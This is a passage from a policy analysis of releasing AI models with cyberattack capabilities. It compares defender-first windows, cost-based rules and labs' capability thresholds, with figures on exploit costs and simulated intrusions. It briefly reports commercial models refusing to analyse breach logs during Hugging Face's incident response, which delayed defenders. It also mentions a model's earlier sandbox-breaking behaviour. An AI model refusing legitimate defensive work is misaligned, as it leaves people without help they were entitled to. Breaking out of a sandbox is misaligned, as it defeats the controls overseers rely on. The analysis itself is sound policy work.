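| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 13 months (λ = 0.95) | 1 year | 0.70 |
| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 13 months (λ = 0.95) | 3 months | 0.42 |
| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 6 months (λ = 2) | 1 year | 0.55 |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 3 months (λ = 4) | 1 year | 0.11 |

The third row is roughly what would happen if skilled attackers relied on open-weight models, which trail closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months. But Commey warns that the gap between release dates isn't the same as the time an attacker needs to obtain and use a substitute.

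In the last row, a longer window would hardly help. Even if the window never closed, the chance would be only 0.11. Helping defenders work faster would help much more, since cutting their average time from two years to five months would raise the chance from 0.11 to 0.38.

The formula describes a single typical defender with early access and doesn't cover anyone else. If the selected defenders look after 30% of the software that attackers might target, and each has a 0.70 chance of finishing in time, the window protects only about 21% of that software on average.

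### Which policy comes out best

Commey scores each policy by its benefits, minus the harm attackers do and a one-off penalty for losses the lab can't reverse. At the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores slightly higher than publishing the weights immediately with safeguards. Commey advises against treating that length as a recommendation, because the model allowed windows of at most two years and the best one was close to that limit.

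Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the two substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and how fast defenders deploy protection. The table shows how often each policy scored highest, first with the main input ranges and then with wider ones.

| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
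| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, controlled access scored highest in only 7.7% of combinations, and minimally restricted weights did so in 0.5%. Controlled access can therefore look like a poor choice or one of the two best, depending on which values an analyst finds plausible. The percentages aren't probabilities that a policy is right, and nobody has measured most of the inputs.

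Opportunistic misuse affected the ranking more than the speed at which skilled attackers find substitutes. Controlled access scored highest in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. It scored highest in 25.3% of cases when skilled attackers were slowest to find substitutes and in 12.9% when they were fastest. The benefits of wider access also mattered more than the speed of skilled attackers. A lab that studies only how soon skilled attackers will catch up would therefore miss two inputs that affect the ranking more.

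### Why equal access may leave defenders no better off

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a conclusion more favourable to a defender-first window. It models security as a race between an attacker and a defender, who each attempt one step a week. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it. Each side's chance of completing a step depends on which AI model it has.

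If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, with the success rates that Landolt and colleagues assume, gives these times:

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

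The defender finishes first if it alone gets the better model. If both sides get it, the defender saves three weeks but the attacker saves more than four, which doubles the attacker's lead.

The full game also lets the attacker work backwards from a published fix to an exploit. When both sides move from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 on the paper's measure, and the defender's losses hardly change. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. A defender-first window of 24 weeks brings the frequency of attacks back to 0.27 and cuts the defender's losses by about a quarter.

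These results rest heavily on the weekly success rates, which nobody has observed. Landolt and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 benchmark scores and other evidence, then asked it to estimate the rates as each of five kinds of security expert. For GPT-4o, the same estimates imply that the defender ships a fix in about 35 weeks and the attacker needs 39. So the defender can finish first despite having more steps, depending on how much the model helps with each one.

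Landolt and colleagues tested their result by varying the rates to reflect how much the five invented experts disagreed. A defender-first window was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the trials, depending on which models they compared. But all five experts were the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. The best length for the window is even less certain. It is 24 weeks if the two sides compete over two flaws and 12 weeks if they compete over one. It also depends on how much the lab loses by delaying, for which there are no public data.

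The game also assumes that the attacker stays one model behind until the window closes. A skilled attacker would have a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 24 weeks at Commey's baseline rate, and a 60% chance at λ = 2. So the window's benefit is probably smaller than Landolt and colleagues calculate, at least against skilled attackers.

### What defenders did with early access

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shows how much a well-prepared defender can do. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws that the model had found, 180 of them high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

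An earlier search with Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes, according to the announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). The better model explains only part of the increase, because Mozilla had also improved the software it uses to run such searches and sort the results. We don't know how many attacks the fixes prevented, because Mozilla doesn't usually build exploits to check which flaws an attacker could use, and breaking into Firefox normally takes several flaws.

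Mozilla had paid engineers and a system it had already tried on public models, and most software projects have neither. When λ is 0.95 in Commey's formula, a defender who needs a month on average has a 93% chance of finishing within a one-year window, while one who needs two years on average has a 26% chance.

A head start also doesn't let defenders find every flaw. In November, OpenAI announced that its newer GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Each new generation of models may therefore start another race between attackers and defenders.

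Fixes have come much more slowly in the open-source software that Anthropic scans itself. By 2 November, Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 629, or 12%. The share of real flaws patched is probably somewhat higher, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and some may be false alarms.

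As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, or 14%. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public. It also reported that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but that average can include only flaws already patched. Several maintainers were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

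These figures give a rough idea of μ. If the reports were three months old on average in November, a patch rate of 12% corresponds to a μ of about 0.5, the slow case in the table. With a μ of 2.5, 46% of them would have been patched. The average age of the reports isn't public, so this is only an illustration.

The security company VulnCheck gives a lower count of 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. Neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products. Those partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May, so the public counts may leave out most of the benefit of early access.

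VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. That could mean the fixes came in time, or that attackers weren't interested in those flaws to begin with.

Attackers could also find a flaw that only Anthropic has reported. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, apparently because other people had found them first.

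### When a fix shows attackers the flaw

A patch protects people only once they install it, and until then attackers can use it to find the flaw. Landolt and colleagues cite evidence that the time from a patch to a working exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Meanwhile, the average fix takes about 63 days to reach affected systems.

In their game, the share of machines with the patch installed rises steadily from zero to 100% over those nine weeks, so an attacker who has an exploit one week after the patch is released can still use it on 89% of machines. The real share may be higher, because 63 days is an average and they treat it as the point by which everybody has installed the patch. Their estimates also imply that an attacker with Mythos Preview needs more than three weeks to turn a patch into an exploit, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that it now takes hours.

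A defender-first window therefore has to last until users have installed the fixes. Writing a patch takes two weeks and installing it takes nine, for a total of 11 weeks, not counting the time a flaw waits for somebody to check and report it. Software makers can shorten this delay. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Mozilla has released new versions of Firefox more often since September, so fixes reach users sooner.

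### Saxe's case for broad access

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models makes us…*, argues that labs should stop withholding AI cyber capabilities. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before anyone else sees it. They may also gain more from better models, which change little for a skilled and well-funded team that can already break into any organisation it chooses. Defenders are losing, so they have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly.

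Saxe also doubts that restricting closed models does much to stop attackers. Open-weight models are only months behind, and attackers can remove their safeguards and train them further for hacking. Attackers are also unlikely to rely on a closed model, because the lab can monitor and block them. Saxe therefore wants labs to offer their best closed models widely, monitor their use, and respond quickly to abuse.

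Saxe thinks American labs should release stronger open weights too, even though this would help some attackers. Otherwise, much of the computing in democracies could come to depend on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls, and Saxe considers that dependence a far greater danger. Stopping the spread of these capabilities would also take more cooperation between the United States and China than the two countries have shown on other issues.

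Most attackers get in through ordinary weaknesses such as outdated software, missing two-factor authentication and accounts with too many privileges. Defenders could use AI to fix these on a large scale. Saxe adds that criminals have for several years had AI tools for deceiving people and haven't transformed their operations with them.

Some evidence from 2026 supports this case. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool to business customers in public beta, Claude Opus 4.7 helped patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times the number of patches in Anthropic's open-source programme by November. Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to companies fixing their own code, but many of those companies would have been left out of a programme for about 50 selected partners.

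Restrictions can also delay a defender during an attack. According to Commey, when Hugging Face was breached in July 2026, it first asked commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, and Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2.

The main objection is that opportunistic attackers lack the substitutes that skilled ones have. If skilled teams can already break in anywhere, then most of the new danger from a release comes from people who can't yet. In Commey's model, these people get the full benefit of a release, and more of them attack as access gets easier.

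How long that lasts depends on open models. Once someone publishes a comparable open model, opportunistic attackers have a substitute too, although it may not be easy to run. The developer of Kimi K3, for example, recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. The objection is therefore strongest in the first months after a new capability appears, and for work that no open model can yet do.

Saxe proposes monitoring to counter opportunistic attackers. Commey's results don't test this proposal well, because Commey's model has no separate policy for a monitored service that anyone can join. In May, Anthropic thought no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which roughly matched an early version of Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated attack.

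In the earlier example, where opportunistic attackers could add $4 billion of harm a year, release would reduce total harm only if monitoring stopped more than about a third of that added harm. If monitoring stopped 90% of it, release would reduce total harm by more than $2 billion a year.

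## Capability thresholds and cost-based rules compared

When labs decide whether to release a model, they mostly test it against capability thresholds in their own safety policies instead of estimating who would find a substitute first. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR survey that found such thresholds in 9 of 12 published policies. But several of these thresholds refer to bottlenecks, scarce experts or added harm, so they already partly reflect attackers' costs.

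### What the thresholds say

The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. The company promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August 2026, but still applied the old wording in September. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

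| Lab and level | What the model can do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Finds and exploits zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal | None |
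| Google, uplift level 1 (cyber) | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic (cyber) | No threshold | – |
| OpenAI, High (biology) | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical (biology) | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help | None |
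| Google, uplift level 1 (biology) | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | The best AI models of 2023 |

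(The biology rows also cover chemical weapons and, for Google, radiological and nuclear ones.)

Anterola and colleagues class both of OpenAI's cyber levels, High and Critical, as capability-based and Google's as based on uplift. The capability-based label clearly fits Critical, which describes an absolute ability. High is harder to classify because whether a model removes an "existing" bottleneck depends on what attackers can already do. If an open-weight model already found and exploited flaws automatically, a new model that did the same would arguably remove no bottleneck. However, a lab can test for OpenAI's examples of removing a bottleneck without knowing anything about substitutes.

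Cost also affects which dangers OpenAI tracks. One of its criteria is that attackers couldn't already cause the harm with tools such as those of 2021, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". OpenAI drew these criteria partly from Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework, the source of the "uniquely enable" test mentioned earlier.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the closest to a cost rule. It concerns a single bottleneck, the few hundred or so specialists in the world who could do the work. A model meets the threshold if a team with millions of dollars could use it instead of recruiting one of them. The baseline stays at 2023, so later models from rivals don't affect whether a model meets the threshold.

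In its earlier policy, Anthropic said that models able to greatly enhance sophisticated cyberattacks might pose serious risks, but it put off setting a threshold. It dropped the category from version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, yet still restricted Claude Mythos Preview two months later. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cyber work. So a lab's written thresholds are an incomplete guide to what it withholds.

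### What happens once a model crosses a threshold

A lab doesn't usually have to withhold a model that crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it releases a model at its High level. At its Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

Google's threshold describes harm, which Google can't observe before it releases a model. It therefore runs capability tests and sets an "alert threshold" meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google's staff and outside experts assess how close it is to the critical level.

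After checking a model against its capability thresholds, Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, partly by considering what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google regards the risk added by its own release as probably low. A Google model can therefore cross a threshold measured against a world without generative AI and still be acceptable to release because a rival's model is just as dangerous. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause allows a similar adjustment.

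Anthropic can also justify going ahead partly by comparing its models with competitors' models. If it does so when the overall risk from AI is high, it must publish the comparison and explain how much it mattered. If the comparison was a major factor, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. So none of the three labs relies on capability thresholds alone. The thresholds determine when a lab must look closely at a model, and comparisons with other models can affect what it does next.

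### The case for absolute thresholds

A lab can test for an ability before release without knowing how many criminals there are or what they pay. This testing can also be quick. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra took less than a month, while trials with people have taken most of a year. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, further tests had persuaded OpenAI that Astra was over the threshold. During one test of known flaws, for example, the model found two zero-days and used them in an attack.

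Absolute thresholds are also harder to dispute. If a lab's own experts have watched its model break into a well-defended browser, the lab can't easily claim that the model lacks the ability. It can still dispute what counts as "many" or "hardened" systems, but it has less to dispute than it would with an estimate of worldwide damage.

An absolute threshold stays fixed regardless of what rival labs release. If it moved each time, a series of small releases could together greatly reduce attackers' costs without any lab ever crossing it.

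But labs can rewrite their thresholds, as Anthropic did. The first version of its policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the world could be less safe. That concern is reasonable, but it also means Anthropic kept its earlier commitment only until it judged that the drawbacks of keeping it alone were too great.

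The wording can also miss dangerous models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High cyber level as vague and points out that AI might greatly help human hackers before it could automate their work. A model that let one person do the work of ten would be a serious danger without clearly automating anything. The review also said the Critical level sounded extremely high, but OpenAI placed a model there less than a year and a half after publishing the definition.

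### When an attack had no price before

Defenders of absolute thresholds can object that the cost rule seems not to apply to the most alarming case, an attack that nobody could previously buy at any price. If a model can break into a type of system that no attacker has ever broken into, the lab has no figure for C₀, the cost of the attack without the model.

One reply is that the attacker's cost has fallen from infinity (C₀) to a finite number (C₁). The ratio C₁/C₀ is then zero, which is the strongest possible reason to withhold the capability. Both rules lead to the same decision, so they no longer seem to disagree.

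The reply creates a new problem, because the ratio is zero whether the attack now costs $50,000 or $50 million, even though hardly anyone could afford the higher price. The lab can avoid this by calculating how many successful attacks a given budget buys. An attacker with $1 million could previously buy none. They can now buy 20 if each attack costs $50,000, but still none if each costs $50 million.

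The lab also has to establish that the attack was impossible before, which means asking experts to judge what the best attackers were able to do. The lack of a price isn't enough evidence, because it may only mean that nobody wanted the attack or that sellers kept quiet.

An attack is usually unavailable to some attackers and expensive for others. A ransomware gang can't buy an iPhone exploit from Crowdfense at any price, but a government can buy one for several million dollars. If a model produces an equivalent exploit for $50,000, the gang's cost falls from infinity and the government's falls by about 99%. Both drops are large, but the gang gains something it never had, while the government saves money on something it may already own. A cost rule can capture this difference only if it uses a separate C₀ for each kind of attacker, and a single absolute threshold can't capture it.

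The two rules again give different results for the second model. Suppose the first model carries out a previously impossible attack for $50,000, and its developer publishes the weights. Six months later, another lab has a model that does the same for $40,000. C₀ is now $50,000 and the ratio is 0.8, so under the cost rule the second lab has little reason to withhold its model. Under the capability rule, the lab withholds the model because it is still over the threshold.

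Capability thresholds and cost-based rules differ on whether a rival's release should change the baseline, so treating the original cost as infinite doesn't help to choose between them. The cost rule seems to describe correctly what withholding the second model would achieve. Attackers would pay an extra $10,000 per attack, and defenders would lose a useful tool. But if every lab expects to be free to release once another lab has, they all have less reason to try to prevent the first release.

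### The case for cost rules

A cost rule can apply to models on either side of a capability threshold. A model below the threshold that can't write an exploit might still make extortion much cheaper by sorting stolen documents. The capability rule also doesn't distinguish between models above the threshold. OpenAI's framework has no level beyond Critical, so it would give the same rating to a successor to Astra that halved the cost of an attack and one that cut it by 95%. The second would need much stronger safeguards or a much smaller group of users.

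A cost rule also makes a lab consider what withholding a capability achieves. If attackers can already do the same work for the same money, withholding it mainly inconveniences the lab's legitimate customers, and a capability test alone would not show this.

The first difficulty with cost-based rules is that price estimates vary widely. In the earlier example of a model that breaks into small companies for $300 each, the ratio was 0.68 using Darkweb IQ's average price for access, but it would be 0.003 using Rapid7's. A cost-based rule can therefore lead to opposite decisions about the same model, depending on which average is used.

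The choice of baseline can matter just as much. In an invented example, a new model does a job for $400, and the lab withholds the model if the ratio of that cost to the baseline cost is below 0.5.

| Baseline | Cost of the job | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | $10,000 | 0.04 | Withhold |
| Best open-weight model | $1,000 | 0.40 | Withhold |
| A rival's public service | $500 | 0.80 | Release |

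The rival's service belongs in the baseline only if attackers can use it for this task. If its safeguards stop most of them, the open-weight model is the better comparison. A lab that wants to release the capability has a reason to overlook those safeguards.

The lab has the same interest at every other step. It can choose an attack in which its model helps with a cheap stage, or assume that attackers are already very skilled. It can also run a small trial and report that it found no significant effect. If a model doubled novices' odds of success, a trial like Hong and colleagues' would still have a 64% chance of finding no significant effect, and a lab that relied on that result would release the model.

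Reversing the burden of proof would help, because the lab would then have to show that its model doesn't cut attackers' costs by more than the limit. A lab that had to rule out a halving of the labour cost could not have relied on Hong and colleagues' trial, whose results were consistent with an even larger cut. OpenAI did something similar for Astra when it tightened controls because it could not rule out the Critical level. The drawback is that a lab with poor data may withhold a harmless model.

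Anthropic's requirement for extra approval also makes it harder to rely on a convenient baseline. But the board is still responsible for a company that earns money from releases, so an outside check on the baseline would be more useful.

### Combining an ability with a cost limit

Labs already write costs into some thresholds outside cybersecurity and biology. One way Anthropic's models could meet its threshold for automated research is by being able to replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what those employees cost. Google's threshold for automating its research teams similarly refers to "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". An AI system that could do the work only at a thousand times the cost of human staff would not qualify under either test.

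Anterola and colleagues propose a comparable rule for cyberattacks. A model crosses their threshold if it can reliably complete an entire simulated attack within a fixed token budget. "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a corporate network, is the best-known test of this kind.

Without a fixed token budget, the result of a capability test would depend on how many tokens the lab used. Suppose a model completes the attack in 10% of runs with 100 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget adds ten percentage points. With 1.6 billion tokens, it would succeed in 50% of runs. Two labs could therefore test the same model and accurately report success rates of 10% and 50%.

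The budget also has to include retries, because otherwise even a weak model would eventually pass. At a 10% success rate, a lab would need 22 runs, or 2.2 billion tokens, for a 90% chance of at least one success.

However, the same number of tokens costs different amounts on different models. For the price of 100 million tokens from Claude Opus 4.6, an attacker could buy about 7 billion from DeepSeek V4-Pro. A dollar limit would better reflect what matters to attackers, but a price cut could then push a model over the threshold without any change in its abilities. A token limit is better for comparing models and a dollar limit for estimating who can afford the attack, so a lab should report both.

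"Reliably" also has to be defined as a specific success rate. Suppose it means at least 50%, and a lab makes ten runs. The lab needs at least nine successes to be 95% confident that the model is above that rate, and at most one to be equally confident that it is below. GPT-5.5, with two or three completions out of ten, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with seven, both fall in between. Both would count as over the threshold if the lab had to prove that its model was below it, but neither would if somebody else had to prove that the model was above it. More runs would shrink the range of unclear results, and each costs only a few hundred dollars.

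A threshold set at finishing the simulated network attack would have separated Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6 in April 2026, because Opus 4.6 never finished it. The threshold is less useful now that several models have finished the attack and the leading ones have also broken into a harder simulated network. Labs would have to replace the test regularly, which would bring back some of the drift that a fixed threshold is meant to prevent.

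Anterola and colleagues' threshold also misses most of the harm they estimate, which comes mainly from phishing and fraud. It is therefore better suited to controlling advanced hacking than to keeping total losses below a limit.

### Using estimates of harm to set the threshold

Anterola and colleagues build on a 2024 paper by Leonie Koessler and colleagues, who recommend expected harm as the common measure for misuse. Koessler and colleagues want labs to use estimates of expected harm to choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds. They consider the estimates too unreliable for labs to decide each release directly from them.

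Suppose a lab will accept at most $500 million a year in added harm. It expects a new model to lead to 1,000 extra attempts a year at a certain attack, with $2 million of damage per success. The limit allows 250 successes, so the lab sets its threshold at a 25% success rate. If there could be as many as 4,000 attempts, the threshold falls to about 6%.

The estimate is no more accurate than before, but the lab makes it earlier, so it can publish its assumptions and let outsiders criticise them before it has a finished model to sell. When the model is ready, staff only have to measure its success rate. The lab would still need to revise the threshold when attackers gained a new substitute or defences improved. Making these revisions on fixed dates would make it harder to change the rule just to let a particular model through.

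Cost data from criminal markets and computing bills are too rough to justify fine distinctions between two models, but they can help a lab decide whether its threshold should concern exploits, reconnaissance or something else.

### What the law requires

GovAI notes that the labs' own frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. These laws leave the labs a lot of freedom to choose between capability thresholds and cost-based rules.

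California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Developers must explain in the framework what thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't set those thresholds. It defines catastrophic risk by its outcome, a single incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach with the same figures.

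SB 53 also contains a limited comparison with substitutes. It excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form without a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). The exclusion therefore covers information available in a public library, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. It resembles Google's baseline of a world without generative AI, but applies only to information.

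California's legal definition of catastrophic risk covers much smaller disasters than some labs' policies do. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. If a model made a $2 billion cyberattack likely, it could pose a catastrophic risk under California law without posing a risk of severe harm under OpenAI's framework, although OpenAI says its safeguards also address lesser harms. Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, but the company is still subject to the law and addresses the legal definitions in separate compliance documents.

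The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, is more specific. For each serious risk, signatories have to define measurable tiers of model capability, and they may add estimates of risk. A lab could therefore base its Californian framework largely on attackers' costs, but a signatory to the EU code would also need capability thresholds.

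## Choosing which capabilities to restrict, and how

A lab can estimate attackers' costs for each capability separately and choose a form of release for each, rather than making one decision for the whole model. A model may make exploits far cheaper while hardly changing the cost of a phishing email, and a lab that runs the model on its own servers can block one kind of request and allow the other.

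### A procedure for one capability

The lab can work through five steps:

1. Name the capability and the attacker, such as writing browser exploits for a ransomware gang.
2. Estimate C₀, the cost of the cheapest way this attacker could already get the work done. Hired experts, market prices and other models all belong here, but only if the attacker can really use them.
3. Estimate C₁, the cost of the same work with the new model and no safeguards, including failed attempts.
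4. Estimate how much the capability would help defenders, and which ones.
5. Choose open release, safeguarded access for the public, trusted access for vetted users, or no outside access.

If C₁ is close to C₀, withholding achieves little and the lab can release the capability openly. If C₁ is much lower, the lab has to ask how much its safeguards add to the cost of each attack. Call this amount s. The attacker will use the substitute or the safeguarded model, whichever is cheaper, so the attack costs

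min(C₀, C₁ + s)

Releasing a model leaves the attacker no better off as long as its safeguards add a cost s of at least C₀ − C₁, where C₀ is the cost of a job with the best substitute and C₁ is its cost with the new model before safeguards. If a job costs $5,000 with the substitute and $1,000 with the new model, safeguards that add $4,000 are enough, even if a determined attacker can eventually get past them.

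If the safeguards add less than that, the lab should limit the capability to vetted users. It should keep the capability to itself if defenders would gain little, or if it can't tell defenders from attackers. The answer may be different for a gang and a government, because C₀ differs between them. The lab still needs to compare with a fixed date, or it won't notice many small cuts adding up.

### Epoch AI's analysis of Mythos Preview

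Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of this procedure because it improved more in some areas than in others. In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, into the index that put the model about seven months ahead of trend. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a 90% range of one to five. Some comparisons had found little difference between the two models. Epoch AI explains that some of these used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks on which both models were close to the maximum score.

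Epoch AI did not determine how much better Mythos Preview was, on a fixed budget, at finding flaws in source code, because no benchmark was hard enough to compare the best models at this task.

The best evidence on the cost of exploits comes from a test on Firefox. Anthropic first ran it with Claude Opus 4.6, using flaws the model had already found in the browser. That test produced two working exploits and cost about $4,000, or $2,000 for each exploit. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with the next model, Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

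Mythos Preview also cost more to run, at more than twice the price per token of its successor. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* describes that successor as double the price of Anthropic's Opus models. If the repeat cost five times as much as the original test, or $20,000, each exploit would have cost about $110, 94% less than with Opus 4.6.

A criminal could not have used these exploits on an ordinary copy of Firefox, because Anthropic had switched off some of the browser's protections, including the one meant to contain this kind of attack. Anthropic had also sent Mozilla only 112 bug reports, so many of the 181 exploits must have targeted the same flaws. The test is still useful for comparing the two models.

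Another of Anthropic's tests gives a rough comparison of how well the models find flaws. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 parts of open-source programs and graded the worst crash it could cause by severity. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 260 crashes at the two mildest levels and one at the next level. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two mildest levels and took full control of ten programs.

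The number of mild crashes therefore rose about 2.3 times, while the price per token rose more than four times. If both models used the same number of tokens per run, a crash cost nearly twice as much with the newer model. An attacker looking for ordinary bugs would have done better to buy more runs of Opus 4.6. But crashes are a crude measure of flaws, and the newer model may find flaws that the older one would miss however often it ran. The newer model also saves time by raising fewer false alarms.

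Exploit-writing was also the larger expense. Anthropic estimated that finding a Firefox flaw with Opus 4.6 cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it. If finding the flaw cost $200 and exploiting it cost $2,000, making the search free would save an attacker 9% of the total, while cutting the cost of the exploit to $110 would save 86%. Cheng and colleagues cite exploit-writing as one of the main reasons for the restricted release in April.

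### Four capabilities compared

The table applies the procedure to Mythos Preview as things stood in spring 2026. The figures are rough, and several depend on assumptions from earlier examples.

| Capability | Cost with a substitute | Cost with Mythos Preview | Gain for defenders | Missing evidence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | About $200 (Opus 4.6) | Perhaps no lower | Large | Both models on the same budget | Safeguarded access |
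| Writing exploits | About $2,000 (Opus 4.6) | About $110 | Moderate | Cost with all browser protections on | Trusted access |
| Running whole intrusions | About $5,000 (20 hours of expert work) | About $830 (6 successes in 10, at $500 a run) | Moderate | Success against live defenders; actual price of a run | Trusted access |
| Writing phishing messages | Cents (almost any model) | Cents | Small | Whether more people fall for the messages | Open release |

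The ability to find flaws falls under safeguarded access because defenders gain a lot from it and attackers may save nothing. The evidence is too weak to justify dropping safeguards altogether. If a test on equal budgets showed that Mythos Preview found serious flaws at a tenth of the old cost, the choice would be much harder.

The figures for whole intrusions come from "The Last Ones", AISI's undefended simulated corporate network. Mythos Preview also has a clear lead on other tests. Epoch AI reports that it finished 29.2% of runs on a set of complete simulated attacks from the testing company Irregular, while the later Opus 4.8 finished 16.6%. Defenders gain too, because they can use the models to test their own networks. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that the latest models did a year's worth of such testing in under three weeks.

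Phishing is different because the writing was already almost free. Mythos 5 launched at $50 per million output tokens, so a 500-token email costs 2.5 cents even with a very expensive model. A better model could still matter if it fooled more people. If three recipients in 1,000 fell for a message instead of two, the cost per victim would drop by a third. A lab could measure that improvement, but withholding the capability would mean blocking ordinary business emails.

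### Can a lab separate finding flaws from exploiting them?

In spring 2026, a gap seemed to have emerged naturally between the ability to find software flaws and the ability to exploit them. Opus 4.6 could find flaws in Firefox but exploit hardly any, which Anthropic considered an advantage for defenders. Anthropic also warned that the gap was unlikely to last very long, and it announced Mythos Preview about two months after releasing Opus 4.6.

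A lab probably can't train a model to be good at patching flaws but not at exploiting them, or the reverse. Carlini and colleagues didn't train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. They attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which they say also make it better at patching flaws.

Defenders also need exploits to check that a flaw is real. If they can search for flaws but can't test them, they get a longer and less useful list. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix.

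Labs can separate the skills more easily by controlling access. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, scans a customer's code, watches for changes and tracks fixes. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through this product without passing the company's vetting. They get the model's findings but can't ask it for whatever they like. An attacker could open such an account and scan open-source code that other companies use, but would still have to turn the findings into exploits.

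### What Anthropic did

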